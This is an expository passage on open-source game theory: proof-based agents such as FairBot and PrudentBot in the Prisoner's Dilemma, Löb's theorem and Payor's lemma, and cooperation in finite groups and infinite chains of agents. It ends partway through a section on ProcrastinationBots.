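# Reasoning about unbounded populations of agents that inspect one another's source code

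## Programs that read one another, and three meanings of "unbounded"

Open-source game theory studies games whose players are computer programs that can read one another's source code before acting. It combines game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, with mathematical logic, which supplies methods for proving what programs do. The field began in the 1980s with pairs of programs, and most of its theorems are still about pairs. Populations are harder to reason about. If there are a thousand agents, or infinitely many, and each one's action depends on what every other agent will do, it is not obvious that the question of what they all do has an answer, let alone a provable one.

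### The Prisoner's Dilemma with readable code

Nearly all the work starts from the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or to defect (D), neither knowing the other's choice, and they play only once. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, use the traditional payoffs, with the first player's payoff listed first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
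|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

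Each player now submits a program instead of an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns C or D, and the players get the payoffs for those two actions. A program that receives the other players' code is called a transparent agent. The simplest examples, CooperateBot and DefectBot, ignore their input and always return C and D respectively. But a program can also base its action on the code it reads, which leaves a gap in the earlier argument for defecting. That argument compared a player's two options while holding the other player's action fixed. Here, a player who switches programs also changes the input to the opponent's program, and so may change the opponent's action.

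LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, trace the first use of this gap to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. Each found a program, now called CliqueBot, that cooperates when the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Howard wrote it in BASIC, and McAfee expressed it as a formula of recursion theory.

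CliqueBot needs access to its own code. The standard method is to have the program rebuild its code when it runs, which avoids storing a complete copy that would itself have to contain a copy, and so on. The program can be made from this template: "Let s be the text that results from filling the blank in ___ with a quotation of that same text. If the opponent's code equals s, cooperate; otherwise defect." Filling the blank with the template itself, in quotation marks, gives a complete program of finite length. When the program runs, it fills the blank in the quoted template the same way, so s is the program's own code, character for character. Programmers call this quining. Logicians have a version for sentences, the diagonal lemma (used below), which yields a sentence that refers to itself.

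Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and get 3 each. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. But it compares only text, so adding one blank space to one copy's code makes the two defect against each other, even though the programs still do the same thing in every other match. A list of acceptable opponents would help a little, but somebody would have to write it in advance. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) object in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that all the relevant reasoning would then happen outside the program.

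### Program equilibrium

Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the subject's solution concept in *Program Equilibrium*. A program equilibrium is a choice of programs, one per player, from which no player gains by submitting a different program alone. Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium because if one player submits anything else, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and that player gets at most 1 instead of 3. Two DefectBots also form one, so readable code makes cooperation possible in equilibrium but does not guarantee it.

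Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, which is game theorists' term for a result that allows a very wide range of equilibrium payoffs. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player, whatever the player does; in the table above it is 1. The theorem says that, with any finite number of players, a program equilibrium can produce any combination of strategies, randomised or not, that gives each player at least their threat point. All players submit the same program, which names a strategy for each position in the game. If player i's program differs from this text, the program instead plays the strategy that holds i to the threat point. Suppose the text tells the first player to cooperate and the second to cooperate with probability one half. The first then expects 1.5 and the second expects 4. The first player still cannot do better by submitting a different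 program, because the second player's program would then hold the first to at most 1. Like CliqueBot, this program punishes even a changed blank space. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call these equilibria "very brittle" and instead study programs that run their opponents' code.

### Provability and Löb's theorem

A more robust program would respond to what the opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. One way to find out what the opponent does is to prove it. Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers, with axioms for zero, successor, addition, multiplication and induction. PA can express claims about software because numbers can encode programs and every step of their runs, so "this program returns C on that input" becomes a claim about numbers.

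Numbers can encode proofs too, so for any sentence φ there is an arithmetical sentence, written □φ, meaning that some number encodes a PA proof of φ. "PA proves φ" is a statement about PA made from outside it, whereas □φ is a sentence in PA's own language and can appear as a line in a PA proof. Three facts connect them. If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ, because a given proof can be checked by calculation. PA proves that if φ → ψ and φ are both provable, so is ψ. And PA proves □φ → □□φ, which is the first fact formalized inside PA.

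The statement □φ → φ, "if φ is provable then φ", expresses that PA is reliable about φ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this statement only if it also proves φ. If φ is 0 = 1, a PA proof of the statement would amount to a proof that PA is consistent, and PA would then also prove 0 = 1. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Levine (2026) derives it from Löb's theorem this way in *Math for AI Safety*.

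### Two FairBots

FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. If PA proves only truths, FairBot can't be exploited, because it cooperates only when there is a proof that the opponent cooperates, and so the opponent does. If FairBot actually searched for a proof with no limit on length, it would never halt against DefectBot, because there is no proof to find. LaVictoire and colleagues avoid this by letting their agents consult an oracle, an idealised device that answers whether PA proves a given sentence. Capping proof length also makes the agent halt, but proofs about the agent then need more care.

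Barasz and colleagues prove what two FairBots do when they play each other, a result they credit to Vladimir Slepnev. Their proof uses two separately written FairBots, so it doesn't depend on the agents being copies. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. PA proves □A → B and □B → A. Both follow from reading the code. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof of A, and FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof of B.
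2. PA proves (□A and □B) → (A and B). This puts the two implications of line 1 side by side.
3. PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B). Anyone with a proof that both cooperate can get a proof about either one by adding a step. (Barasz and colleagues label this line a tautology, but it is really a fact about proofs, and PA can verify it.)
4. PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B). This chains line 3 to line 2.
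5. PA proves A and B. This is Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as φ.

Since PA proves B, the proof that FairBot 1 looks for exists, so FairBot 1 cooperates. The same goes for FairBot 2. The argument doesn't depend on the wording of either program, so the two may be written in different programming languages. They may even search in different formal systems, provided that both systems contain a common core to which Löb's theorem applies and that this core can verify that both contain it. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked a version with limited proof length in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

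In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) presented the limited-length version to audiences totalling about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After about five minutes of discussion, about 95% wrongly expected the search to fail and the agents to defect. They usually reasoned that FairBot 1 must prove that FairBot 2 proves that FairBot 1 proves, and so on, and that no finite proof could contain this regress.

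If each agent ran the other's code, each run would start another and none would finish. FairBot instead searches for a proof, which is a finite text and need not retrace the opponent's search. The proof of Löb's theorem shows how such a text can exist. Write E for "A and B". By the diagonal lemma, the same trick that gave CliqueBot its own code, there is a sentence Ψ that PA proves equivalent to □Ψ → E. In words, Ψ means "if this sentence is provable, both agents cooperate". Now suppose, inside PA, that Ψ is provable. Then □Ψ → E is provable, because it is equivalent to Ψ, and □Ψ is provable by the third fact about provability. Therefore E is provable, and by line 4 above E is true. PA has now proved □Ψ → E, which is equivalent to Ψ, so it proves Ψ as well. It follows that PA proves □Ψ, and from Ψ and □Ψ it gets E.

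If each agent's rule were "cooperate exactly when the other cooperates", the equations would be A ↔ B and B ↔ A. They have two solutions, everyone cooperating and everyone defecting, and the rule does not determine which one holds. Such a solution is called a fixed point because the unknowns appear on both sides of the equations. Adding the box gives FairBot's equations, A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A, which have only one solution, mutual cooperation. PA can verify line 4, so by Löb's theorem a proof of cooperation exists. This rules out mutual defection, even though it seems coherent that no proof exists and therefore nobody cooperates.

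The outcome depends on which statement the agents try to prove, not on cooperation being the nicer result. Critch and colleagues also study the mirror image of FairBot, an agent that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. This rule sounds more generous than FairBot's, and the agent never exploits anyone. Yet two such agents defect against each other once their search is long enough, by the same argument with C and D swapped.

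### What programs do, and whether anyone would change them

There are two questions here, and the literature does not always hold them apart. One takes a list of programs as given and asks for their outcome, the list of actions they take when run on one another. The other asks whether the list is a program equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues define the outcome first, as a map from programs to actions, and then define equilibrium in terms of it. For the four agents met so far the map is small enough to write out, with the action of the program on the left given first:

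| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, D | C, D | C, C |
| DefectBot | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| CliqueBot | D, C | D, D | C, C | D, D |
| FairBot | C, C | D, D | D, D | C, C |

Both players cooperate when FairBot meets CooperateBot and when it meets another FairBot, but only the second pair is a program equilibrium. Against CooperateBot, the player who submitted FairBot gets 3 but could have gotten 5 by submitting DefectBot. Against FairBot, no program can get more than 3, because a payoff of 5 would require FairBot to cooperate with a defector.

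Barasz and colleagues regard the missed 5 as a fault, and their remedy is an agent called PrudentBot. It cooperates when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1, which is PA with its own consistency added as an axiom, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test. FairBot passes it, but would fail if PrudentBot looked for that proof in PA alone. FairBot does defect against DefectBot, as the table shows, but PA cannot prove this. Such a proof would have to establish that PA contains no proof of a certain falsehood, which amounts to PA proving its own consistency.

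Critch and colleagues argue that outcomes deserve study in their own right, whether or not the designers are in equilibrium. They point out that designers who cannot foresee what their programs will do against one another cannot reliably choose the best program, so it makes little sense to model them as having done so. The programs also need not come from a strategic calculation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write the programs, with access to the opponent's code from the previous round, and such programs have an outcome whether or not they form an equilibrium.

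There may also be no outcome, because two programs that each run the other and wait for the answer never return an action. Tennenholtz rules this out by allowing only programs without loops. Duclaux and colleagues assume that every program in the permitted set halts on every other, but for large populations that is much of what one would like to prove.

### Three meanings of "unbounded"

"An unbounded population of agents" can mean a single game with n players, where n is any finite number. Each program receives the code of the other n − 1, and a theorem has to hold for every n. Tennenholtz's folk theorem is of this kind. Another example is the question of whether n agents cooperate if each cooperates exactly when it proves that all the others do. The claim "all the others cooperate" is then a conjunction of n − 1 sentences, so it can be expressed in PA however large n is.

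"Unbounded" can also mean an infinite family of programs, of which only two meet at a time. This adds no difficulty if the family consists of FairBots, no two with the same code, because the five lines above apply to any pair of them, so every pair cooperates. But suppose the members refer to one another, so that agent 1 decides by proving something about agent 2, agent 2 by proving something about agent 3, and so on without end. Every match still has two players, but the definition of agent 1 never reaches an agent that can be understood on its own. Barasz and colleagues exclude such chains. Their theory covers modal agents, whose actions depend only on what is provable about the opponent's actions. A modal agent may consult the opponent's behaviour towards third parties only if those are simpler agents than itself. *Infinite Modal Combat* (Kramár, 2015) studies agents without that restriction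 and reports an earlier proof that one such family, the ProcrastinationBots, cooperate with each other.

The remaining meaning is one game with infinitely many players, all acting on one another's code. Tennenholtz's definitions assume a finite set of players, and some of the constructions fail when the set is infinite. A CliqueBot would have to compare its code with infinitely many others and could stop early only if it found a mismatch, so among perfect copies it would never act. Proof search looks more promising, because a finite proof by induction can cover infinitely many cases. But "everyone else cooperates" now needs a quantifier, "for every k, agent k cooperates", because PA cannot write out an infinite conjunction. PA can prove every instance of such a claim without proving the claim itself. For example, PA proves for each number k that k does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, but it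 does not prove the statement for all k, which expresses PA's own consistency.

Logicians also use "unbounded" for a proof search with no limit on length. This sense describes a single agent's resources, not the number of agents. The two FairBots above are unbounded in this sense only.

Barasz and colleagues end their paper with a list of open problems, two of which bear on populations. The first is games with more than two players. They remark that it is easier to imagine two agents agreeing to cooperate than three agents agreeing on how to divide a prize that they lose unless a majority accepts some split. Later work addresses part of the first problem. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the definition of a modal agent to games with any finite number of players, and Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, proves a cooperation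 theorem for groups, stated for three agents. The second problem is whether there are tractable ways to study agents whose rules contain quantifiers as well as □. Their example is an agent that cooperates with Y only given a proof that Y is unexploitable, which is a property of Y's behaviour against every possible opponent. In a game with infinitely many players, even the rule "cooperate if everyone else provably does" contains both a quantifier and □.

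## Proof-based agents in groups of any finite size

Two FairBots have exactly one outcome, which a five-line proof establishes. This is due to the form of their rules, so any finite group of agents whose rules have the same form also has exactly one outcome, and a short mechanical procedure computes it.

### Modal agents

Barasz and colleagues describe this form with modal formulas. A modal formula combines unknowns such as p and q with the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false), the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and the operator □. It is fully modalized if every unknown is inside a □. For example, □p → □¬q is fully modalized, but p ∧ □q is not, because p is outside the □.

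An agent X is a modal agent of rank 0 if there is a fully modalized formula φ(p) such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves that X cooperates with Z exactly when φ holds, where p stands for "Z cooperates with X". The formula for a modal agent of higher rank may also use sentences of the form "Z cooperates with Y", where Y is a fixed modal agent of lower rank. CooperateBot (φ = ⊤), DefectBot (φ = ⊥) and FairBot (φ = □p) all have rank 0. PrudentBot has rank 1 because its formula refers to its opponent's action against DefectBot. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because an extra blank space in an opponent's source code can change its action, whereas a modal agent acts the same way against any two opponents that PA can prove always act alike.

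In a game with n players, let Aᵢ be the sentence "agent i cooperates". The programs then give a system of n equations, Aᵢ ↔ φᵢ(A₁, …, Aₙ), in which every φᵢ is fully modalized. An agent's formula may mention its own action, but Barasz and colleagues prove that for two players there is always an equivalent formula that does not.

### Why every unknown must be inside a box

The equation A ↔ A has two solutions and A ↔ ¬A has none. If we replace the A on the right-hand side with □A, which means that PA proves A, each equation has exactly one solution. By Löb's theorem, A ↔ □A makes A provable. The equation A ↔ ¬□A describes an agent that cooperates unless PA proves that it does, and its solution is ¬□⊥, the sentence expressing PA's consistency. Since PA is consistent, this agent cooperates, although PA cannot prove it.

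Two theorems make this general. They belong to GL, the modal logic of provability, whose theorems PA can prove whatever arithmetical sentences replace the unknowns. The modal fixed point theorem concerns a formula φ(p, q₁, …, qₘ) in which p occurs only inside boxes. There is then a formula ψ(q₁, …, qₘ), without p, such that GL proves

ψ(q₁, …, qₘ) ↔ φ(ψ(q₁, …, qₘ), q₁, …, qₘ).

The theorem solves for one unknown, but a group of n agents has n unknowns. We can eliminate them one at a time, as in school algebra: solve the first equation for A₁, substitute the solution into the other equations, solve the next for A₂, and so on. This works because any other unknown that was inside boxes in φ stays inside boxes in the solution ψ, so each substitution leaves a system of the right form. After n rounds, each agent's action is equivalent to a formula containing only □, ⊥, ⊤ and connectives.

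By the uniqueness theorem, this answer is the only one. Suppose S and T both solve p ↔ φ(p), and let D be the sentence S ↔ T. If PA proves D, then S and T are interchangeable inside every box. The unknown in φ appears only inside boxes, so φ(S) and φ(T) are equivalent, and therefore so are S and T. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □D → D, and by Löb's theorem it proves D. For a group, D is a conjunction of n such equivalences, and the argument is the same. If an unknown appeared outside a box, □D would not justify replacing S with T there, and the argument would fail.

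### Evaluating a group level by level

Finding the outcome does not require writing any proofs. One can calculate truth values at successive levels, numbered from 0:

1. At level 0, count every formula that begins with □ as true, and work out each agent's action from its rule.
2. At each later level, count □φ as true if φ was true at all earlier levels, and as false otherwise. Work out the actions again.
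3. Stop when two successive levels give the same value to every boxed formula. The actions at that point are the outcome.

Level 0 represents the assumption that PA is inconsistent and so proves everything. Level 1 represents the assumption that PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, and later levels continue the pattern. All these assumptions are false if PA proves only truths, but the values the procedure settles on are the real ones. PA proves exactly those sentences about such agents that are true at every level. PA+k, the theory formed by adding a consistency axiom k times, proves those that are true at every level from k onwards.

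The procedure always stops. Once a boxed formula becomes false, it stays false, because the level at which its content failed remains among the earlier levels. The m different boxed formulas can therefore change at most m times in total, so the values settle by level m.

Some groups need all of those levels. One example is a line of ten agents in which agent 1 is DefectBot and every other agent cooperates exactly when PA proves that the agent before it cooperates. At level 0, agents 2 to 10 all cooperate. Agent 2 defects from level 1 onwards because agent 1 defected at level 0. Each later agent starts defecting one level after the agent before it, so agent 10 defects only from level 9. The group has nine boxed formulas, and its actions change nine times. All ten agents end up defecting, but proving that agent 10 defects takes PA+9.

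### Everyone cooperates if everyone else provably does

Let each of n agents cooperate exactly when PA proves that all the others cooperate. Write E for "all n agents cooperate" and Oᵢ for "all agents other than i cooperate".

1. PA proves □E → □Oᵢ for every i, because a proof that everyone cooperates yields a proof about any n − 1 of them.
2. PA proves □Oᵢ → Aᵢ for every i, from agent i's code.
3. PA proves □E → E, by combining the n implications □E → Aᵢ.
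4. PA proves E, by Löb's theorem.

For n = 2, this is the argument for two FairBots. A larger group makes the conjunctions longer but adds no new kind of step. In the level-by-level evaluation, everyone cooperates at level 0, so everyone cooperates at level 1, and so on for every later level.

If PA proves only truths, none of these agents cooperates while another member defects. The drawback is that a single DefectBot makes the entire group defect from level 1 onwards, even if the group has a million members.

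### Groups that tolerate some defectors

A less demanding rule is to cooperate exactly when PA proves that at least k of the others do. PA can express "at least k of the others cooperate" without quantifiers, as a disjunction of conjunctions. With ten agents and k = 6, there are 84 conjunctions, one for each way to choose six of the other nine agents.

Suppose that three of the ten are DefectBots and the other seven follow this rule with k = 6. At level 0 the seven cooperate, so each has exactly six cooperating companions, which meets the threshold. They therefore cooperate at level 1, and the same calculation repeats at every later level. This can also be proved directly. If PA proves that all seven cooperate, then for each of them it proves that six others do, so all seven cooperate. By Löb's theorem, all seven cooperate even without the assumption that PA proves it.

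With k = 7, the seven again cooperate at level 0, but each still has only six others cooperating with it. "At least seven others cooperate" is therefore false at level 0, so its box is false from level 1 onwards and all ten agents defect.

The thresholds can differ. If six of the seven agents keep k = 6 and the other has k = 7, that agent defects from level 1. Each of the six then has only five cooperating companions at level 1, so they all defect from level 2. A single higher threshold therefore prevents cooperation among six agents who would have accepted three defectors. In general, the procedure starts with every threshold agent cooperating and removes those whose thresholds are not met, until it reaches the largest group whose members all have enough companions. Without the box, the rule with k = 6 would have a second solution in which everyone defects.

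### A ring with no consistent answer until "provably" is added

All the threshold rules respond to cooperation with cooperation. The theorems also cover agents that respond to it with defection. Put three agents in a ring, each of which cooperates unless PA proves that its neighbour cooperates:

A₁ ↔ ¬□A₂, A₂ ↔ ¬□A₃, A₃ ↔ ¬□A₁.

At level 0 all boxes are true, so all three defect. Because everyone defected at level 0, the boxes are false at level 1, so all three cooperate. The boxes stay false from then on, so the outcome is mutual cooperation.

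If "PA proves that" is dropped, the equations become A₁ ↔ ¬A₂, A₂ ↔ ¬A₃ and A₃ ↔ ¬A₁. Following them around the ring gives A₁ ↔ ¬A₁, so no assignment of actions works. The box removes the contradiction because each agent's action then depends on what PA proves about its neighbour, rather than on what the neighbour does. Each agent's neighbour cooperates, but PA cannot prove it, since the claim fails at level 0. Each agent therefore follows its rule by cooperating, though it would have defected if PA had proved that its neighbour cooperates.

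That result depends on how strong a theory each agent uses. Suppose agent 1 searches for its proof in PA+1 while the other two keep using PA. Agents 2 and 3 still cooperate from level 1 onwards, so PA+1 proves that agent 2 cooperates, and agent 1 defects. The outcome is still unique, but agent 1 now exploits agent 2, whose cooperation it could not prove in PA.

### PrudentBot and its stronger theory

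In modal form, PrudentBot's rule against an opponent X is

□(X cooperates with PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → X defects against DefectBot).

The second box amounts to a proof in PA+1, because proving a sentence in PA+1 is the same as proving in PA that the sentence follows from PA's consistency. The levels show what this buys:

| Sentence | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates with DefectBot | true | false | false |
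| PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot | true | false | false |
| PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot | true | true | false |
| PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot | true | true | true |
| PrudentBot cooperates with PrudentBot | true | true | true |

FairBot defects against DefectBot at every level except level 0, which PA+1 excludes. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it would defect against FairBot from level 1, and FairBot would defect in return from level 2. PrudentBot would also defect against copies of itself, since it acts the same way as FairBot against DefectBot at every level.

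A simpler agent could not do the same. A rank-0 agent considers only how its opponent acts towards it. Barasz and colleagues prove that if PA proves that such an agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that it cooperates with CooperateBot. In that case PA also proves that FairBot cooperates back, so the agent has the same information about both opponents and treats them alike. To tell them apart, an agent must consider how its opponent acts towards a third party.

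Barasz and colleagues add that using a theory much stronger than PA+1 for the second check would let PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without making it less safe. A comment under *Is there only one FairBot* (2026) gives an example of an agent that cooperates exactly when PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This agent cooperates with itself and never cooperates with a defector, but PrudentBot defects against it because the agent still cooperates with DefectBot at level 1. A PrudentBot that made its second check in PA+2 would cooperate with it.

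### Payor's lemma

The n-agent proof relies on Löb's theorem, whose proof needs an auxiliary sentence that refers to itself. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* replaces the theorem with a lemma by James Payor: if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. The proof takes six lines.

1. x → (□x → x). This is a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x). This follows from line 1, because a proof of x can be extended to a proof of □x → x.
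3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. □x → x. This chains line 2 to line 3.
5. □(□x → x). PA has just proved line 4, so PA also proves that line 4 is provable.
6. x. This follows from lines 5 and 3.

From line 4, Payor finishes the proof by using the assumption a second time, though one could also finish by citing Löb's theorem. The proof needs no auxiliary sentence and, unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, does not use the fact that □φ implies □□φ. The self-reference is instead in the agents' rules, which have to mention the agents' own provable cooperation.

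In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), Critch reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates" and □x → x as saying that the group is trustworthy, meaning that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it will. The lemma's assumption is then that the group cooperates if it verifies that it is trustworthy in this sense.

In Critch's group theorem, each member has its own proof system, which must extend PA. Let E be "everyone cooperates", and let □φ now mean that all the members' systems prove φ. Each member cooperates if its own system proves □E → E. Together, these conditions give □(□E → E) → E, so by Payor's lemma everyone provably cooperates. The argument works for any finite number of members.

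One reader worried that a member might prove that E has no proof. □E → E would then be trivially true for that member, who would cooperate for no good reason. This cannot happen if all the members use PA, because PA, if consistent, cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable in PA. If one member is then a DefectBot, the others cooperate at level 0 and defect from level 1 onwards, as they should.

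The worry is justified when members use different proof systems. Suppose one member uses PA+1, another uses PA, and a third is a DefectBot. PA can refute E from the DefectBot's code, so PA could prove E only if it were inconsistent. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, and therefore that PA does not prove E. So □E is false and □E → E is trivially true, and the member that uses PA+1 cooperates with a defector.

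Critch estimates that the lemma shortens the argument from roughly 18 lines of logic to 6. The 18 lines include a proof of Löb's theorem, which is needed only once for all groups. Given the theorem, the n-agent proof above has four lines. So the lemma's advantage is more that it assumes little about □ than that it shortens the proof.

### A new proof for an old agent

Some of the later discussion has been about whether Payor's condition also describes a better agent. For two players the condition is A ↔ □(□A → B), where A is the agent's own cooperation and B the opponent's. The agent cooperates exactly when PA proves that if the agent provably cooperates, the opponent cooperates.

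*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong from March 2026, favours this version because the reasoning is easier to picture. A Kripke frame is a set of possible worlds and a relation that specifies which worlds are visible from which. □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world visible from it. The levels described above form a Kripke frame in which the worlds visible from each level are all the lower levels.

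Suppose two agents follow Payor's rule and the first defects at world w₀. Its condition fails there, so at some world w₁ visible from w₀, □A is true and the second agent defects. The second agent's condition therefore fails at w₁, so at some world w₂ visible from w₁, □B is true and the first agent defects. But □A at w₁ requires the first agent to cooperate at w₂, which is a contradiction. This argument goes two worlds deep, which the author likens to imagining you imagining me. The author's proof for the original FairBots went four worlds deep and needed the auxiliary sentence.

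*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026) restates the same idea in ordinary words. A player betrays an opponent if it defects despite a proof that the opponent cooperates. A fair player cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent does not betray it. Fair players never betray anyone, because a proof that the opponent cooperates is also a proof that the opponent does not betray them. A fair player who knows that the other is fair therefore cooperates.

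Payor's condition makes the proofs easier, but it defines the same agent as FairBot's rule. Substituting □B for A in the condition gives □B ↔ □(□□B → B), which holds in both directions. From left to right, a proof of B gives a proof that anything implies B. From right to left, PA proves □B → □□B, so a proof of □□B → B gives a proof of □B → B, and Löb's theorem then gives a proof of B. So □B is a solution, and by the uniqueness theorem it is the only one. *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*, a July 2026 follow-up to the Kripke-frame post by the same author, announced this result. The proof that the two rules agree still depends on Löb's theorem.

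The same holds for groups if all members use PA and cooperate exactly when Critch's condition □(□E → E) holds, where E is the statement that everyone cooperates. By Löb's theorem, this condition is equivalent to □E, so each member cooperates exactly when PA proves that everyone does, including that member. In symbols, this is Aᵢ ↔ □(Aᵢ ∧ Oᵢ), where Aᵢ means that member i cooperates and Oᵢ means that all the others do. The only solution for Aᵢ is □Oᵢ, which is the rule "cooperate if all the others provably do". Critch's theorem and the n-agent proof are therefore about the same agents.

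Since the agent is the same, it has the same limits. Commenters on the March post discussed whether proofs of defection need a consistency assumption, and the author then tried the match against DefectBot. PA alone does not prove that the Payorian agent defects in that match, which is the level 0 problem again.

A proposed Payorian PrudentBot was to cooperate if PA proved both that the opponent would cooperate if the agent provably cooperated, and that the opponent would defect if the agent provably defected. Against FairBot, the second claim fails at level 0, where FairBot always cooperates, so the new agent defects from level 1 and FairBot defects from level 2. Making the second claim conditional on PA's consistency restores cooperation with FairBot. But a level-by-level calculation shows that the repaired agent also cooperates with CooperateBot, something PrudentBot was designed not to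 do. The original PrudentBot avoids this by testing its opponent against DefectBot, which PA can prove outright will defect.

Abram Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb* (November 2025) compares Löb's theorem with Payor's lemma. It calls □x belief, □x → x reliability, and □(□x → x) trust. By Löb's theorem, trust yields belief. By Payor's lemma, if trust provably makes x true, then x is believed. Demski considers cooperation based on Löb's theorem fragile, because a difference as small as that between PA and PA+1 can determine whether agents cooperate. PrudentBot and the ring of three are fragile in this way, but FairBots are much less so, since they cooperate even when they use mutually incompatible theories, as long as those theories share a suitable core.

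His other objection is that with probabilities, trust no longer yields belief, since a person can be confident that their beliefs about x are accurate while thinking x very unlikely. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) likewise starts from the observation that Löb's theorem fails when probabilistic belief replaces proof. Payor's condition and FairBot's rule are equivalent because of that theorem, so they may not be equivalent with probabilities. Demski expected Payor's lemma to carry over better, but had not found a general decision procedure based on it.

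## Proof-based agents in infinite families

The method for finite groups solves the agents' equations one unknown at a time, so it never finishes if there are infinitely many agents. Suppose each agent n cooperates exactly when PA proves that agent n+1 cooperates, so that Aₙ ↔ □Aₙ₊₁. Substituting agent 1's equation into agent 0's gives A₀ ↔ □□A₂, substituting agent 2's gives A₀ ↔ □□□A₃, and an unknown always remains. It is not even obvious that any sentences A₀, A₁, A₂, … satisfy all the equations.

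### One formula for the whole family

The solution is to replace the infinitely many sentences with one formula A(n), where the variable n is the agent's number. PA should prove

for all n, A(n) ↔ □A(n+1).

Inside a box, n stands for a particular number, so □A(n+1) means that PA proves the sentence about that one agent.

A diagonal lemma with a parameter supplies such a formula. For any condition G(x, n) on the code x of a formula and a number n, there is a formula ψ(n) such that PA proves, for all n, ψ(n) ↔ G(⌜ψ⌝, n), where ⌜ψ⌝ is the code of ψ. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses this lemma to study agents with limited resources.

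The construction is CliqueBot's template with an extra blank for n. If y is the code of a formula with two blanks, let s(y) be the code of the formula obtained by filling the first blank with the number y. Let F be the formula G(s(y), n), whose blanks are y and n, and let f be its code. Filling the first blank of F with f gives G(s(f), n), which is ψ(n). By the definition of s, s(f) is the code of ψ, so ψ(n) is equivalent to G(⌜ψ⌝, n).

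For the endless chain, G(x, n) is the condition that PA proves the result of substituting n+1 into the formula with code x. Each agent's program consists of the same text plus the agent's number, so every program is finite even though the family is infinite.

Everyone in the chain cooperates:

1. PA proves □(for all n, A(n)) → for all n, □A(n+1). A proof about all the agents becomes a proof about any one of them by adding a step.
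2. PA proves (for all n, □A(n+1)) → for all n, A(n). This follows from the agents' code.
3. PA proves that A(n) holds for all n, by Löb's theorem.

The same proof works if each agent requires more. *Yablo's Paradox and Arithmetical Incompleteness* (Leach-Krouse, 2011) studies a chain in which each sentence holds exactly when all later sentences are provable, and shows that PA proves every sentence in the chain.

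Uniqueness also takes one application of Löb's theorem. Suppose φ(n) and φ′(n) solve the same equations, PA proves this for all n at once, and the unknown occurs only inside boxes. Let D be the sentence "for all n, φ(n) ↔ φ′(n)". As with finite groups, PA proves that if D is provable, then φ(n) and φ′(n) are interchangeable inside every box, and so D holds. This is □D → D, so PA proves D by Löb's theorem.

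D must cover all the agents, because an attempt to prove the two solutions equal for agent 0 alone would first need the same result for agent 1, then for agent 2, and so on without end. The theorem also requires a formula that describes the whole family. An infinite list of rules that follows no pattern expressible in arithmetic has no such formula.

### ProcrastinationBot

The ProcrastinationBots are an infinite family of this kind in which each member also uses a stronger theory than the previous one. ProcrastinationBot N cooperates with an opponent X exactly when PA+N proves that X cooperates with ProcrastinationBot N+1. It does not check how X acts towards ProcrastinationBot N itself.

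Here □ᴺ⊥ means ⊥ with N boxes in front. Among the axioms that PA+N adds to PA, ¬□ᴺ⊥ implies all the others. So "PA+N proves φ" can be written as □(¬□ᴺ⊥ → φ), which for N = 0 is equivalent to □φ.

When ProcrastinationBot 0 plays a copy of itself, it needs a proof that ProcrastinationBot 0 cooperates with ProcrastinationBot 1. That depends on whether ProcrastinationBot 1 provably cooperates with a copy of itself, which depends on what ProcrastinationBot 1 does against ProcrastinationBot 2, and so on. Kramár reports that any two ProcrastinationBots nevertheless cooperate. Let p(i, j) mean that ProcrastinationBot i cooperates with ProcrastinationBot j, and let E be the sentence "for all i and j, p(i, j)".

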